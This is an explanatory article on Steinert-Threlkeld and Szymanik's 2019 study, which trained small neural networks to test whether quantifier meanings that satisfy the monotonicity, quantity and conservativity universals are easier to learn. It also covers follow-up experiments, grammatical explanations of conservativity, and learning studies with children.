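# Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's "Learnability and Semantic Universals" (2019)

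## What do quantifier words share across languages, and how could learning explain it?

Words such as "every", "some", "no" and "most" combine with a noun to indicate how much or how many. Linguists call these words, and longer phrases with the same function, determiners. Simple determiners in all known languages seem to share a few properties of meaning, called semantic universals. In *Learnability and Semantic Universals* (2019), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested one possible explanation for three of these universals, that meanings with these properties are easier to learn than meanings without them.

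Shane Steinert-Threlkeld is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Jakub Szymanik was then at the University of Amsterdam. They submitted the paper to the journal *Semantics and Pragmatics* in November 2017, and it appeared in November 2019. They trained small artificial neural networks to judge sentences true or false. They concluded that ease of learning can account for two of the universals, monotonicity and quantity, and that the third, conservativity, probably has a different source.

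### Quantifiers as relations between sets

The meaning of a determiner is a quantifier. Like most work in this field since a 1981 paper by Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper, "Learnability and Semantic Universals" treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In "every student passed", the restrictor A is the set of students, and the scope B is the set of those who passed.

A sentence of this form is true or false in a situation, which is a finite collection of objects, each in or out of A and in or out of B. A situation therefore has four zones: students who passed (A ∩ B), students who did not (A \ B), people who passed but are not students (B \ A), and everyone else. Three familiar quantifiers can be defined as follows, where vertical bars mean the number of members in a set.

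- "Every" holds when A ⊆ B, so that the zone of students who did not pass is empty.
- "At most 3" holds when |A ∩ B| ≤ 3.
- "Most" holds when |A ∩ B| > |A \ B|, so that the students who passed outnumber those who did not.

Logic allows far more relations than these. In a world of only two objects, each object can lie in any of the four zones, which gives 16 situations. A quantifier may be true or false in each situation, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible quantifiers. For n objects the number is 2 to the power 4ⁿ, and languages have single words for very few of these quantifiers.

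The universals concern simple determiners such as "all", "few" and "five". Phrases like "all but five" or "fewer than three" are complex determiners, which can express meanings that no single word does. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik don't fully define the border between the two classes. A word with only one morpheme, the smallest unit of language with a meaning, certainly counts as simple. They also count "most" as simple, although some linguists analyse it as more than one morpheme.

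### Monotonicity and convexity

If many French people smoke cigarettes, then many French people smoke. The sentence stays true when the scope grows from cigarette smokers to all smokers. A quantifier is upward monotone if, whenever it holds of A and B, it also holds of A and any larger set that includes B. "Few" works the other way. If few French people smoke, then few French people smoke cigarettes. A quantifier is downward monotone if, whenever it holds of A and B, it also holds of A and any smaller set contained in B. A quantifier is monotone if it is either upward or downward monotone.

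The monotonicity universal goes back to Barwise and Cooper. In the 2019 wording, all simple determiners are monotone. This excludes a simple determiner meaning "at least 6 or at most 2". If two students passed, "at least 6 or at most 2 students passed" is true. The sentence becomes false if a third student passes, and true again once six have passed. "An even number of" is even further from monotone, because the sentence's truth value changes with each additional student who passes.

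Numerals are a hard case for the 2019 paper's claim that all simple determiners are monotone. If "three" means exactly three, it is not monotone, because "three students passed" becomes false if one more student passes and also if one fewer does. The paper lists "five" as a simple determiner, so its claim is right only if "five" means at least five and hearers infer the upper limit because the speaker did not give a higher number. This view is common in semantics, but some linguists think that a bare numeral has only the exact meaning. The Polish word "kilka", a simple numeral usually glossed as "between three and nine", raises a similar problem. Dictionaries differ on its bounds, and it is an open question whether the upper bound is part of the word's meaning or something hearers infer.

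Like all monotone quantifiers, "exactly three" and "between three and nine" are convex, meaning that they have no gaps. If a convex quantifier holds of a smaller B and of a larger B that includes it, it also holds of every B in between. Every conjunction of an upward and a downward monotone quantifier is convex too, including "exactly three", which amounts to "at least three and at most three". In the book manuscript *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) therefore loosen the universal to say that single-morpheme determiners express monotone quantifiers or conjunctions of monotone quantifiers. This returns to Barwise and Cooper's original wording, which is about simple noun phrases and already allows conjunctions. The Universals Archive, an online catalogue of proposed universals, quotes it in the entry *Universal 1203*.

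"At least 6 or at most 2" is false for three, four and five but true for every other number, so both the strict and the loose wording of the universal exclude it. The experiments compared this quantifier with a monotone one. If the monotone quantifier is easier to learn, that result fits both wordings equally well.

### Quantity

A quantifier is quantitative if its truth depends only on how many objects are in each of the four zones, not on which objects they are or on their order. "At least three" is quantitative because rearranging the people in a line doesn't affect whether at least three of them are tall. "The first three" is not, because rearranging the line can change whether the first three people are tall.

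Edward Keenan and Jonathan Stavi proposed a slightly weaker universal in 1986. They held that swapping the members of a single collection never changes whether a sentence with a one-morpheme determiner is true. This rules out a one-morpheme determiner meaning "Susan's", which depends on a particular person. Stanley Peters and Dag Westerståhl extended the requirement in 2006 to comparisons between different collections, and the 2019 paper adopts their stronger version. A word that meant "every" for one collection and "some" for another of the same size would satisfy Keenan and Stavi's condition but not Peters and Westerståhl's.

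Besides "the first three", the quantity universal excludes any single word for "all except engineers". Whether "all students except engineers must take a creative writing class" is true depends on which students are engineers, so counting students and class members is not enough to determine it. One of the journal's referees pointed out that many languages have a word for "first". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that "first" alone is not a determiner. In "the first house is blue", it looks like an adjective modifying "house", and the determiner is "the".

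### Conservativity

"Every student passed" is equivalent to "every student is a student who passed" because "every" is conservative. A quantifier is conservative if it holds of A and B exactly when it holds of A and A ∩ B. People who passed but are not students don't affect whether the sentence is true. In 1981, Barwise and Cooper formulated the universal that simple determiners are conservative, though in different terms. The term "conservative" comes from Keenan and Stavi. Many linguists extend the universal to complex determiners.

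To show what the universal excludes, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik invent a determiner, "equi". "Equi students are at the park" would mean that the number of students equals the number of people at the park. Suppose there are 20 students, and 5 of them are at the park with 15 strangers. The sentence is true, because both numbers are 20. If "equi" were conservative, the sentence would stay true when we counted only the students at the park, but the numbers are then 20 and 5, and it is false. "Equi" is therefore not conservative, and no known language has such a word.

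The English word "only" looks like a counterexample. "Only students passed" is true when nobody outside A is in B, so it depends on the members of B outside A, which are supposed to be irrelevant. It is also not equivalent to "Only students are students who passed", which cannot be false. The usual reply, also given in Magri's (2015) *Universals on Natural Language Determiners from a PAC-learnability Perspective*, is that "only" is an adverb. It can stand in front of a whole noun phrase ("only some students passed") or a verb ("she only smiled"), and "every" can do neither.

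A defence of this kind could easily become circular. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede in their manuscript that whether conservativity is a universal depends on whether "only" counts as a determiner, and that with grammatical words the same property may be used both to define the category and to state a universal about it. Here the evidence is about where "only" can appear in a sentence, which is independent of conservativity, so the defence seems fair.

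"Many" is a harder case for conservativity, because "Many Norwegians won medals" can mean that Norwegians made up a large share of the medal winners. On that reading, which Westerståhl pointed out in 1985, the sentence's truth depends partly on winners from other countries, who are in B (medal winners) but not in A (Norwegians). Some linguists answer that "many" is an adjective that comes in degrees, like "tall". Others note that this reading is conservative with respect to B instead of A, and try to bring it under the ordinary definition. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik mention both replies without choosing between them, and take all three universals as given for the rest of the paper.

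### Learning as a smaller search

One way to connect universals with learning is to suppose that a child who hears a new determiner considers only meanings that satisfy the universal, and so has fewer to search. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call this the "fencing-in" argument. It resembles Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn constraints, and some semanticists have concluded from it that the meanings of determiners are innate.

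Keenan and Stavi supplied the best-known numbers on how many quantifiers conservativity rules out. For a conservative quantifier, it makes no difference whether an object outside A is in B, so the four zones reduce to three. With two objects, that leaves 9 distinct situations, so only 2⁹, or 512, of the original 65,536 quantifiers are conservative. Keenan and Stavi considered conservativity an extremely strong constraint.

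The restriction may still be of little use to a learner. Steven Piantadosi, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2013 that most of the excluded meanings are so implausible that a learner would quickly discard them without it, and that the hard part is choosing among the few plausible candidates. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *Learning and the language of thought*, which contains an earlier version of their simulation, Piantadosi points out that a reduction from 65,536 meanings to 512 is a factor of 128, or 7 bits, the equivalent of seven yes-or-no answers.

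His simulated learner used Bayesian inference, weighing each candidate meaning by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. It had to learn eight determiners, among them "the", "every" and "most", from up to 2,000 labelled sets of coloured animals, with roughly a tenth of the labels unreliable. It chose among 699 distinct meanings. Restricting it to conservative meanings helped very little. Even a learner that started with only the meanings it needed, and just had to match them to the words, did substantially better only on "a", "two" and "most". However, his learner favoured short formulas from the outset, so many odd meanings were improbable before it saw any data. A learner without that preference might gain more from a restriction on meanings.

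Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik raise a more basic objection, that the fencing-in argument might explain why there are universals at all but cannot explain why languages have these particular ones. Any restriction makes the space smaller, including countless restrictions that no language obeys.

Magri had made the same complaint four years earlier, and tried to repair the argument mathematically. He used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for calculating how many labelled examples a learner needs to be very likely to reach a small error. That number depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible combination of true and false labels matches some available meaning. Magri held the noun fixed and calculated this dimension for a collection of n objects. For unrestricted meanings it is 2ⁿ, which for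 20 objects is 1,048,576. For monotone meanings it is at least the number of ways to choose half of the objects, here 184,756, and it still grows exponentially. For meanings that are both conservative and quantitative it is only n + 1, or 21.

So some restrictions make learning much easier, while others barely help. Magri also proved that narrowing the monotone meanings to the upward monotone ones doesn't help further, which weakens the claim that any restriction would make learning easier. But his results do little to explain monotonicity. The networks later showed an advantage for monotone quantifiers and none for conservative ones, nearly the reverse of Magri's results. The two findings need not conflict, because Magri measured how hard a whole class of meanings is to learn in the worst case, while the networks had to learn particular quantifiers from random examples.

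### Learning as a preference for easy meanings

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik defend the learnability hypothesis, the hypothesis that universals hold because meanings that satisfy them are easier to learn than meanings that do not. The 2026 manuscript illustrates this with a heat map of all possible meanings, where warm meanings are easy to learn, cold ones are hard, and languages mostly have words for the warm ones. Unlike a strict limit on possible meanings, this account can explain why one property is universal and another is not. It also allows exceptions, since other pressures might occasionally lead a language to adopt a hard-to-learn meaning.

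Ease of learning can explain what languages share only if it affects which meanings get words. The paper's linking hypothesis is that languages are more likely to give single words to meanings that are easier to learn. Harder meanings can still be expressed by combining words, as in "an even number of". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik find the hypothesis intuitively plausible but do not test it in the paper. They also do not claim that every easy meaning gets a word. "Not all" satisfies all three universals, but apparently no language has a simple determiner for it.

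Peters and Westerståhl had alluded to the argument, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that, as of 2019, nobody had fully worked it out for any semantic universal. They posed what they call the Challenge, which is to choose a universal and provide a model of learning on which expressions that satisfy it are easier to learn than others. Hans-Jörg Tiede (1999) and Nina Gierasimczuk (2007, 2009) had already applied the learning theory of formal languages to quantifiers, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik judged those results too limited in scope to meet the Challenge.

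The Challenge requires a model of learning, but the model need not learn as children do. Different meanings may be easy for different learners. A model that meets the Challenge shows that the learnability hypothesis could be true, but how far the result applies to people depends on how closely the model's learning difficulties resemble theirs.

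## How were the networks tested, and which quantifiers did they learn faster?

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik gave each network a situation and a quantifier, had it predict whether a sentence with that quantifier was true in that situation, and then gave it the right answer. Each network learned two quantifiers at once, one that satisfies a universal and a similar one that violates it. If satisfying the universal makes a meaning easier to learn, the network should become accurate sooner on the quantifier that satisfies it.

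### Turning a situation into numbers

The networks' input represents only objects that are in or out of A and B, with no nouns or verbs. Each object becomes a list of numbers. The first four stand for the four zones, with a 1 for the object's own zone and a 0 for each of the others. The rest stand for the quantifiers in the experiment, with a 1 for the quantifier in the sentence.

An example in the paper has five objects and two quantifiers, "every" and "some". Let A be the students and B the people who passed, and let the sentence be "some students passed". The network then receives these five rows, one at a time:

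| Person | Student? | Passed? | Zone | Quantifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 5 | no | no | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 |

The right answer is "true", because people 1 and 4 are students who passed. If the sentence is "every student passed", the last two numbers in each row change to 1 0 and the zones stay the same. The right answer is then "false", because person 2 is a student who did not pass.

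Every row repeats the quantifier's label, so the network doesn't have to store which sentence it is checking, just as people in similar experiments can usually look back at the sentence. The label is arbitrary, so it doesn't indicate that "at least 6 or at most 2" is a longer phrase in English than "at least 4".

The test is only fair if the networks can in principle learn meanings that violate the universals, so they need to receive the objects in sequence, from all four zones. If they had received only the number of objects in each zone, they would have had no information about order, and none could have learned "the first three". If the input had left out everyone who is not a student, none could have learned a non-conservative quantifier such as "equi".

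### How the networks learn

Situations vary in size, and a simple neural network accepts only inputs of one fixed length. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory. In 2019 LSTMs were a standard choice for sequences, and nobody had designed them to favour monotone quantifiers. The memory is a list of numbers, and after row t it is

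c(t) = f(t) × c(t − 1) + i(t) × n(t)

Here n(t) is possible new content, f(t) sets how much of the old memory to keep, and i(t) sets how much of the new content to add. Both f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the multiplication applies to each number in the memory separately. The network computes f, i and n from the current row and its own previous output. To judge "at least 4", for example, it could keep one number in memory unchanged for most rows and raise it a little for each object in both A and B. The paper does not show whether the trained networks do anything like this.

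After the last row, a final layer produces two probabilities, one for "true" and one for "false", which add up to 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which in this task is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. After every eight examples, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

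These networks were tiny. They had two LSTM layers of 12 units each, which by the paper's equations comes to roughly 2,100 adjustable numbers.

A program generated each example by choosing a length between 1 and 20 objects, a quantifier, and a random zone for each object. It skipped duplicates and then discarded examples until each quantifier was true as often as it was false, since otherwise a network could score well on a rarely true quantifier by always answering "false". The monotonicity experiments started with 100,000 examples and the comparison with "first 3" started with 200,000. "First 3" is true only when the first three members of A are all in B, which happens at most one time in eight in random data, so balancing discards more of the examples. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained the networks on 70% of the remaining examples and tested them on the other 30%.

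Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01, when average accuracy on recent training examples passed 99%, or after four passes through the data. For each quantifier, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found the convergence point, the first step at which test accuracy was above 95% and its average from there to the end of the run was also above 95%. A brief later dip therefore did not disqualify a step. They repeated each experiment 30 times because the starting weights and the data are random.

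### The results

In all four experiments on monotonicity and quantity, the quantifier that satisfies the universal converged earlier. Two further experiments, on conservativity, found no difference.

| Satisfies the universal | Violates it | Trials | t | Average lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | 30 | −9.356 | 1.7 |
| at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | 30 | −15.253 | 2.8 |
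| at least 3 | first 3 | 29 | −7.549 | 1.4 |
| at least 3 | last 3 | 30 | −26.453 | 4.8 |

The t-values come from a paired t-test, which compares the average gap between the two convergence points in a trial with how much that gap varies between trials. A negative value means that the quantifier satisfying the universal was learned first on average. The last column is t divided by the square root of the number of trials, which gives the average gap relative to its spread. In each of the four experiments, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million times.

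The networks did learn "at least 6 or at most 2", only later, as the learnability hypothesis predicts.

The two monotonicity experiments are not fully independent, because "at most 3", the downward monotone quantifier in one, is the exact negation of "at least 4", the upward monotone quantifier in the other. A network that has learned either quantifier could compute the other by swapping its two outputs. The experiments still differ, because each network also learns a non-monotone quantifier, which agrees with "at most 3" in different situations than with "at least 4". But both experiments compare the same non-monotone quantifier with a monotone one whose boundary lies between three and four, so the larger t-value in the downward monotone experiment is no reason to think that downward monotone quantifiers are easier than upward monotone ones.

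In the quantity experiments, one trial with "first 3" was excluded because the network had not quite reached 95% on either quantifier after four passes. A referee for the journal saw a more serious problem, which was that "first 3" might be hard because LSTMs, the type of network tested, can have trouble retaining information from early in a long sequence, and not because the quantifier's meaning depends on order. The first three students may all appear among the first few of 20 objects, and the network must then retain its answer while it processes the rest.

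"Last 3" depends on order just as much, but the objects that matter tend to come near the end. The advantage of "at least 3" grew, when it should have shrunk if poor memory were the whole explanation. Many networks never quite reached 95% on "last 3", and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik lowered the threshold to 93% for this experiment. The lower threshold makes the exact size of the lead hard to compare with those in the other experiments, but the networks' difficulty reaching 95% confirms that "last 3" was hard, which poor memory can't explain.

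### Do the pairs isolate the universals?

The tiny p-values show that training more of these networks on the same quantifiers would give the same results. But the thirty trials for each pair repeat the same comparison, so they provide no evidence about other quantifiers. The two quantifiers in each pair also differ in more than whether they satisfy the universal.

As the number of objects in both A and B rises from zero, "at least 4" changes truth value once and "at least 6 or at most 2" changes twice. To learn the second quantifier, a network must therefore place two boundaries instead of one, and count higher. More cases are also borderline, so a network that counts only roughly will make more mistakes. In a random situation with 20 objects, before balancing, the number in both A and B is right next to a boundary about 32% of the time for "at least 4" and 57% of the time for "at least 6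 or at most 2".

This does not obviously count against the paper. Among quantifiers that depend only on how many objects are in both A and B, the monotone ones are exactly those that switch between true and false at most once as that number grows. Monotonicity may make these meanings easier to learn by giving them fewer boundaries. But other monotone quantifiers can be complicated. A determiner that meant "at least three" when the number of students is odd and "at least seven" when it is even would be upward monotone, since a true sentence would stay true if more of the students passed. Yet it would probably be harder to learn than "at least 6 or at most 2". One such pair would reverse the result, so the claim can only be that monotone quantifiers are easier on the whole, and a comparison with a single non-monotone quantifier is weak evidence for that.

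The quantity pairs have a different weakness. To judge "at least 3", a network can count the students who passed, stop at three, and ignore everyone else. To judge "last 3", it can count in the same way but return to zero whenever a student fails. Both tasks require the same amount of memory, since the network only has to distinguish four states: none, one, two, and three or more. But "last 3" depends on the students who failed as well as those who passed, and so does "first 3". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that "first 3" can seem more complex for this reason. Part of the advantage of "at least 3" may come from having one fewer group to track. "Most", which is quantitative but also depends on both groups, would have been a closer match for "first 3" and "last 3".

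In their 2026 manuscript, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that nobody knows whether the chosen pairs are representative of all monotone quantifiers. In 2019 they had already wanted to train networks on a far wider range of meanings and use properties such as monotonicity to predict how fast each is learned, but technical limitations prevented this.

### Measuring how monotone a quantifier is

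Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld ran such an experiment for monotonicity in *Quantifiers That Are More Monotone Are Easier to Learn* (2025). They generated quantifiers with a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas out of smaller parts. The rules include operations such as taking the intersection or difference of A and B, counting the members of a set, checking whether it is empty, and combining the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the short formula "A \ B is empty" means "every".

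Few of the meanings that come out of such a process are perfectly monotone, but some are closer than others. Fausto Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had defined a degree of monotonicity in 2021, and Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld extended it. The definition starts from the smallest upward monotone quantifier that covers every case in which the original quantifier Q is true. Call it Q↑. It is true in a situation if Q is true there, or would be true with a smaller B. For "between 3 and 5", Q↑ is "at least 3". The degree of monotonicity is the share of the uncertainty about Q that disappears once one knows whether Q↑ is true:

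mon(Q) = (H(Q) − H(Q | Q↑)) / H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when true and false are equally likely and 0 when the truth value is certain. H(Q | Q↑) is the average uncertainty about Q's truth value that remains after one learns the truth value of Q↑.

In a class of three where each student is equally likely to pass or fail, "exactly two students passed" is true in three of the eight possible outcomes, so the uncertainty is 0.95 bits. Q↑ is "at least two students passed", which is true in four of the eight. When Q↑ is false, the original sentence is also false, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. When Q↑ is true, the original sentence is true in three cases out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average of 0 and 0.81 is about 0.41 bits, so the degree of monotonicity is (0.95 − 0.41) / 0.95, or about 0.57.

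If Q is upward monotone, Q↑ is the same quantifier as Q, so knowing whether Q↑ is true removes all uncertainty about Q, and the degree is 1. Carcassi and his co-authors calculated the degree for three quantifiers in situations of a fixed size. "Some" scored 1, "between 3 and 5" scored 0.7517, and "an even number of" scored 0.001. The last score is so low because almost every situation contains a smaller one in which the number is even. Q↑ is therefore nearly always true, and knowing that it is true removes almost no uncertainty about Q.

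A matching measure for downward monotonicity uses larger sets B instead of smaller ones, and researchers can report either measure or combine them. The scores also depend on which situations researchers include. If no situation had more than five students, "between 3 and 5" would be true exactly when "at least 3" is, so it would score 1.

### More monotone, easier to learn

Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld measured ease of learning by the area under the loss curve over a fixed amount of training. If a network learns a quantifier quickly, its loss drops early and the area is small. This measure, unlike the convergence point, gives a usable number even when the network never masters the quantifier.

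This area tended to be larger for less monotone quantifiers. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, call the two measures "well correlated" and show a scatter plot with a fitted line. The plot shows a clear trend, but they do not report a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in difficulty between quantifiers is associated with monotonicity.

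Imel, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) repeated one of the results in a smaller demonstration, using 2,000 quantifiers from a grammar. It appears in *The Unnatural Language ToolKit (ULTK)*, which describes their open-source software. This time they counted the training steps that a network needed to judge each quantifier correctly. Monotone quantifiers typically took far fewer steps than non-monotone ones. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld took part in both studies, so the repetition is not independent, but with 2,000 quantifiers the result no longer depends on the peculiarities of "at least 6 or at most 2".

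Both studies used Transformers as well as LSTMs. A Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can draw on every position in the sequence directly instead of passing a running memory from one object to the next. The order of difficulty was largely the same for both types of network, so the advantage of monotone quantifiers is unlikely to be a side effect of how LSTMs store information. But both types learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, and a learner that works differently might find other meanings easy.

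The larger experiment also covers convex quantifiers such as "between 3 and 5", which the 2019 pairs left out. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, networks found them harder than monotone quantifiers but easier than quantifiers with a lower degree of monotonicity. This result bears on the looser wording of the universal, which allows conjunctions of monotone quantifiers such as these. If "three" means exactly three, it is not one of the easiest meanings for a network to learn, but it is easier than most meanings the universal excludes.

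Sampling quantifiers from a grammar adds an assumption, because the grammar's rules determine which quantifiers are common in the sample. Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter formulas, so simplicity could explain the trend instead. The manuscript's evidence from networks for quantity is still the comparison of "at least 3" with "first 3" and "last 3".

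## Why did conservative quantifiers show no advantage?

The networks learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally fast. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had expected this and called their two experiments on conservativity a "sanity check".

One experiment compared "not all" with "not only". "Not all students passed" is true when at least one student did not pass. "Not only students passed" is true when at least one person who is not a student passed, so "not only" is not conservative. Over 30 trials, the average gap between the two quantifiers' convergence points was small compared with its variation (t = 1.098, p = 0.281).

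The other experiment, suggested by a referee, compared "most" with an invented quantifier, M, which holds when |A| > |B|. "M students passed" would mean that there are more students than people who passed. Again, neither quantifier converged significantly earlier (t = 0.762, p = 0.452). The average gaps in the two experiments were 0.20 and 0.14 standard deviations, far smaller than those for monotonicity and quantity.

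### Why the networks could hardly have shown a difference

A network has to detect whether any row of its input contains the code for "in A only" to judge "not all", and the code for "in B only" to judge "not only". The codes are arbitrary, and the program that generated the situations was equally likely to put an object in any of the four zones.

If we swap these two codes throughout the training data, and also swap the labels of the two quantifiers, we get an equally probable set of training data for the same experiment. So for every run in which a network learns "not all" first, there is an equally probable run in which it learns "not only" first. The expected gap is therefore zero, and a significant result could only have occurred by chance.

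The comparison of "most" with M is less obvious. Both sets include the objects in A ∩ B:

|A| = |A ∩ B| + |A \ B|

|B| = |A ∩ B| + |B \ A|

The members that A and B share cancel out, so |A| > |B| exactly when |A \ B| > |B \ A|. "Most students passed" is true when more students passed than failed, and "M students passed" is true when more students failed than non-students passed. In both cases the network has to determine whether one code is more frequent than another. A network trained on only one of these quantifiers would learn M as easily as "most".

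When a network learns both quantifiers together, the symmetry is not exact. The students who failed matter to both quantifiers, and exchanging groups alone cannot turn each task into the other. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that this could have led to a different result. But there was little room for a difference, because each task does turn into the other if we exchange the students who passed with the non-students who passed, swap the quantifier labels, and swap "true" with "false". The only exception is when the two groups a task compares are the same size, which happens in about an eighth of random situations with 20 objects.

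Other pairs would have had the same problem. "Equi", which holds when |A| = |B|, is a relabelled version of "exactly half", which holds when |A ∩ B| = |A \ B|. Any quantifier that ignores at least one of the four zones becomes conservative if we relabel the ignored zone as "in B only". A non-conservative quantifier could be harder for these networks to learn only for some other reason, such as requiring them to track more zones.

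Unlike the networks, people can use the noun next to the determiner to identify which set is the restrictor. In their 2026 manuscript, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that the networks' input treats the two sets symmetrically, while human learners give the restrictor a special role. The null results are therefore weak evidence against a learning advantage in people.

### Training mostly on conservative quantifiers

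Children hear only conservative determiners, while each network in the 2019 experiments learned one conservative and one non-conservative quantifier. A network trained mostly on conservative quantifiers might learn to ignore objects that are only in B, and then have trouble with a quantifier that depends on them. The 2019 paper leaves this to future work, but Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues had already tested it in *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity* (2018), in response to an earlier version of the paper.

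They trained the same type of network on six quantifiers at a time. Four were common, with 6,000 training examples each, and two were rare, with 750 each. The rare ones were always "all", which is conservative, and "only", treated here as a non-conservative quantifier. All four common quantifiers were conservative in the first experiment, and the number of conservative ones fell by one in each later experiment, until all four were non-conservative in the fifth. They ran each experiment 90 times.

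The mix made no detectable difference. Average final accuracy over the five experiments was 91.17% for "all" and 91.16% for "only". Opposite biases at the two ends of the range could cancel out in these averages, but Mhasawade and her co-authors also compared the two quantifiers at every fiftieth training step and found no significant difference in any experiment. Because they made 305 comparisons, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.000164, so they could have missed a small effect.

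This null result is more informative than the original ones, because an uneven mix of training data breaks the symmetry between A and B. The networks were also sensitive to other differences in difficulty, and learned "not all" more accurately than "most", for example. But every row of the input included the quantifier's label, so a network could learn to ignore a zone for some quantifiers and not for others. It also learned all six quantifiers from scratch at once, whereas a child who meets a new determiner already knows several. Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that the bias they believed children have must be innate or come from something else that their networks lacked, such as information about which set is the restrictor.

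### Conservativity as a product of grammar

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik favour the view that conservativity comes from the way grammar builds sentence meanings, not from a limit on which meanings get words. They admit that their experiments provide no argument for this view. It needs support from elsewhere because it sets aside the one universal that failed their test.

Complex determiners offer some support for a grammatical explanation of conservativity. Many linguists hold that they, like simple determiners, are conservative without exception. A rule of grammar would explain this because it would apply to words and phrases alike. If non-conservative meanings were merely hard to learn, languages should still express them with phrases, as they do other hard meanings.

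Danny Fox, Dominique Sportiche and others proposed one such rule, and Romoli, in *Toward a Structural Account of Conservativity*, worked it out in detail. This structural account starts from an assumption common in syntax, that a phrase like "every book" moves within the sentence before the sentence gets its meaning, although nobody hears the movement. The phrase leaves a copy behind, and the copy still contributes the meaning of its noun. "Ann read every book" then has roughly this structure:

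every book [Ann read the book]

The scope is therefore the set of books that Ann read, not the set of all things she read. In general, the movement replaces B with A ∩ B. Because "every" is conservative, this replacement doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

The same sentence with M, "Ann read M books", should mean that there are more books than things Ann read. If there are 10 books, and Ann read 4 of them and 12 magazines, the intended meaning is false, because she read 16 things. After the replacement, the sentence compares the 10 books with the 4 she read, so it is true. It means only that Ann did not read every book. By the same reasoning, "Ann read equi books" would mean that she read every book. Romoli concludes that such determiners could exist without anyone noticing, because they would be indistinguishable from "every" or "not every".

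The relation usually given for "only", B ⊆ A, would instead become the claim that every book Ann read is a book, which cannot be false. Romoli therefore also has to assume that languages exclude determiners that make every sentence trivial.

A harder problem for the structural account is that linguists often assume subjects can be interpreted without moving. In "M students smoke", M would then keep its non-conservative meaning. Romoli answers that such subjects always move, even if only a short distance, but he grants that this needs independent justification. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also mention an unsolved problem, which is that the account seems to rule out the reading of "many Norwegians won medals" that depends on winners from other countries.

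Knowlton's dissertation *The Psycho-Logic of Universal Quantifiers* (2021), based on joint work with Paul Pietroski, Jeffrey Lidz and others, drops the assumption that a determiner relates two sets. On this view, "every frog is green" means something like "relative to the frogs, everything is green". The noun restricts attention to the frogs, and the rest of the sentence then applies only to them, so green things that are not frogs cannot matter. "Equi" cannot be stated this way, because it would require counting all the green things. Conservativity follows from the form of the meaning, with no need for movement or a ban on trivial sentences.

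Knowlton tested whether people think of the two sets differently. Participants saw a display of coloured circles of various sizes, judged a sentence such as "every big circle is blue", and then said how many circles of some kind there had been. In one of the seven experiments, 48 participants could press a button marked "I don't know!" instead. They pressed it no more often for the big circles than when there was no sentence to judge, but more often for the blue circles and the big blue circles. So they seem to have kept track of the restrictor but not the scope.

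The result for the big blue circles counts against the structural account, which says the scope is exactly that set. But people may use a shortcut that does not mirror the meaning. They can check whether every big circle is blue just by looking for a big circle of another colour. Knowlton replies that keeping track of more groups would have helped participants answer the questions they knew were coming, and that people can follow three groups at once without apparent difficulty. This makes a shortcut less likely but does not rule it out. The experiments with determiners also covered only "every" and "all".

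Neither account explains why a language would come to have such a grammar. Carcassi (2026), in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics*, proposes that this kind of grammar makes the whole system simpler. If the rule that combines a determiner with its two sets already replaces B with A ∩ B, no determiner has to repeat that step. "Some" can then mean just "the second set is not empty", and "every" can mean "the two sets are the same size", which is the meaning of "equi". In his simulations, the languages that best balanced simplicity against accurate communication used a rule of this kind. The model explains why all determiners in a language would follow one pattern, but Carcassi leaves open why the noun always restricts the rest of the sentence rather than the reverse.

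### Experiments with children and adults

The pair "not all" and "not only" came from an experiment with children. In *Conservativity and learnability of determiners* (2013), Hunter and Lidz taught 20 four- and five-year-olds an invented word, "gleeb", which meant "not all" for ten of them and "not only" for the other ten. The children saw cards with boys and girls on a beach or on the grass beside it. They heard that a picky puppet liked a card because "gleeb girls are on the beach", or disliked it because that was not true. After five examples, they sorted five new cards for the puppet.

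Children who learned "not all" sorted 4.1 of the five cards correctly on average, and half of them made no mistakes. Those who learned "not only" averaged 3.1, which was not significantly better than chance, and only one made no mistakes. *Restrictions on the meanings of determiners* (Hunter, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar contrast between a conservative and a non-conservative version of "less than half".

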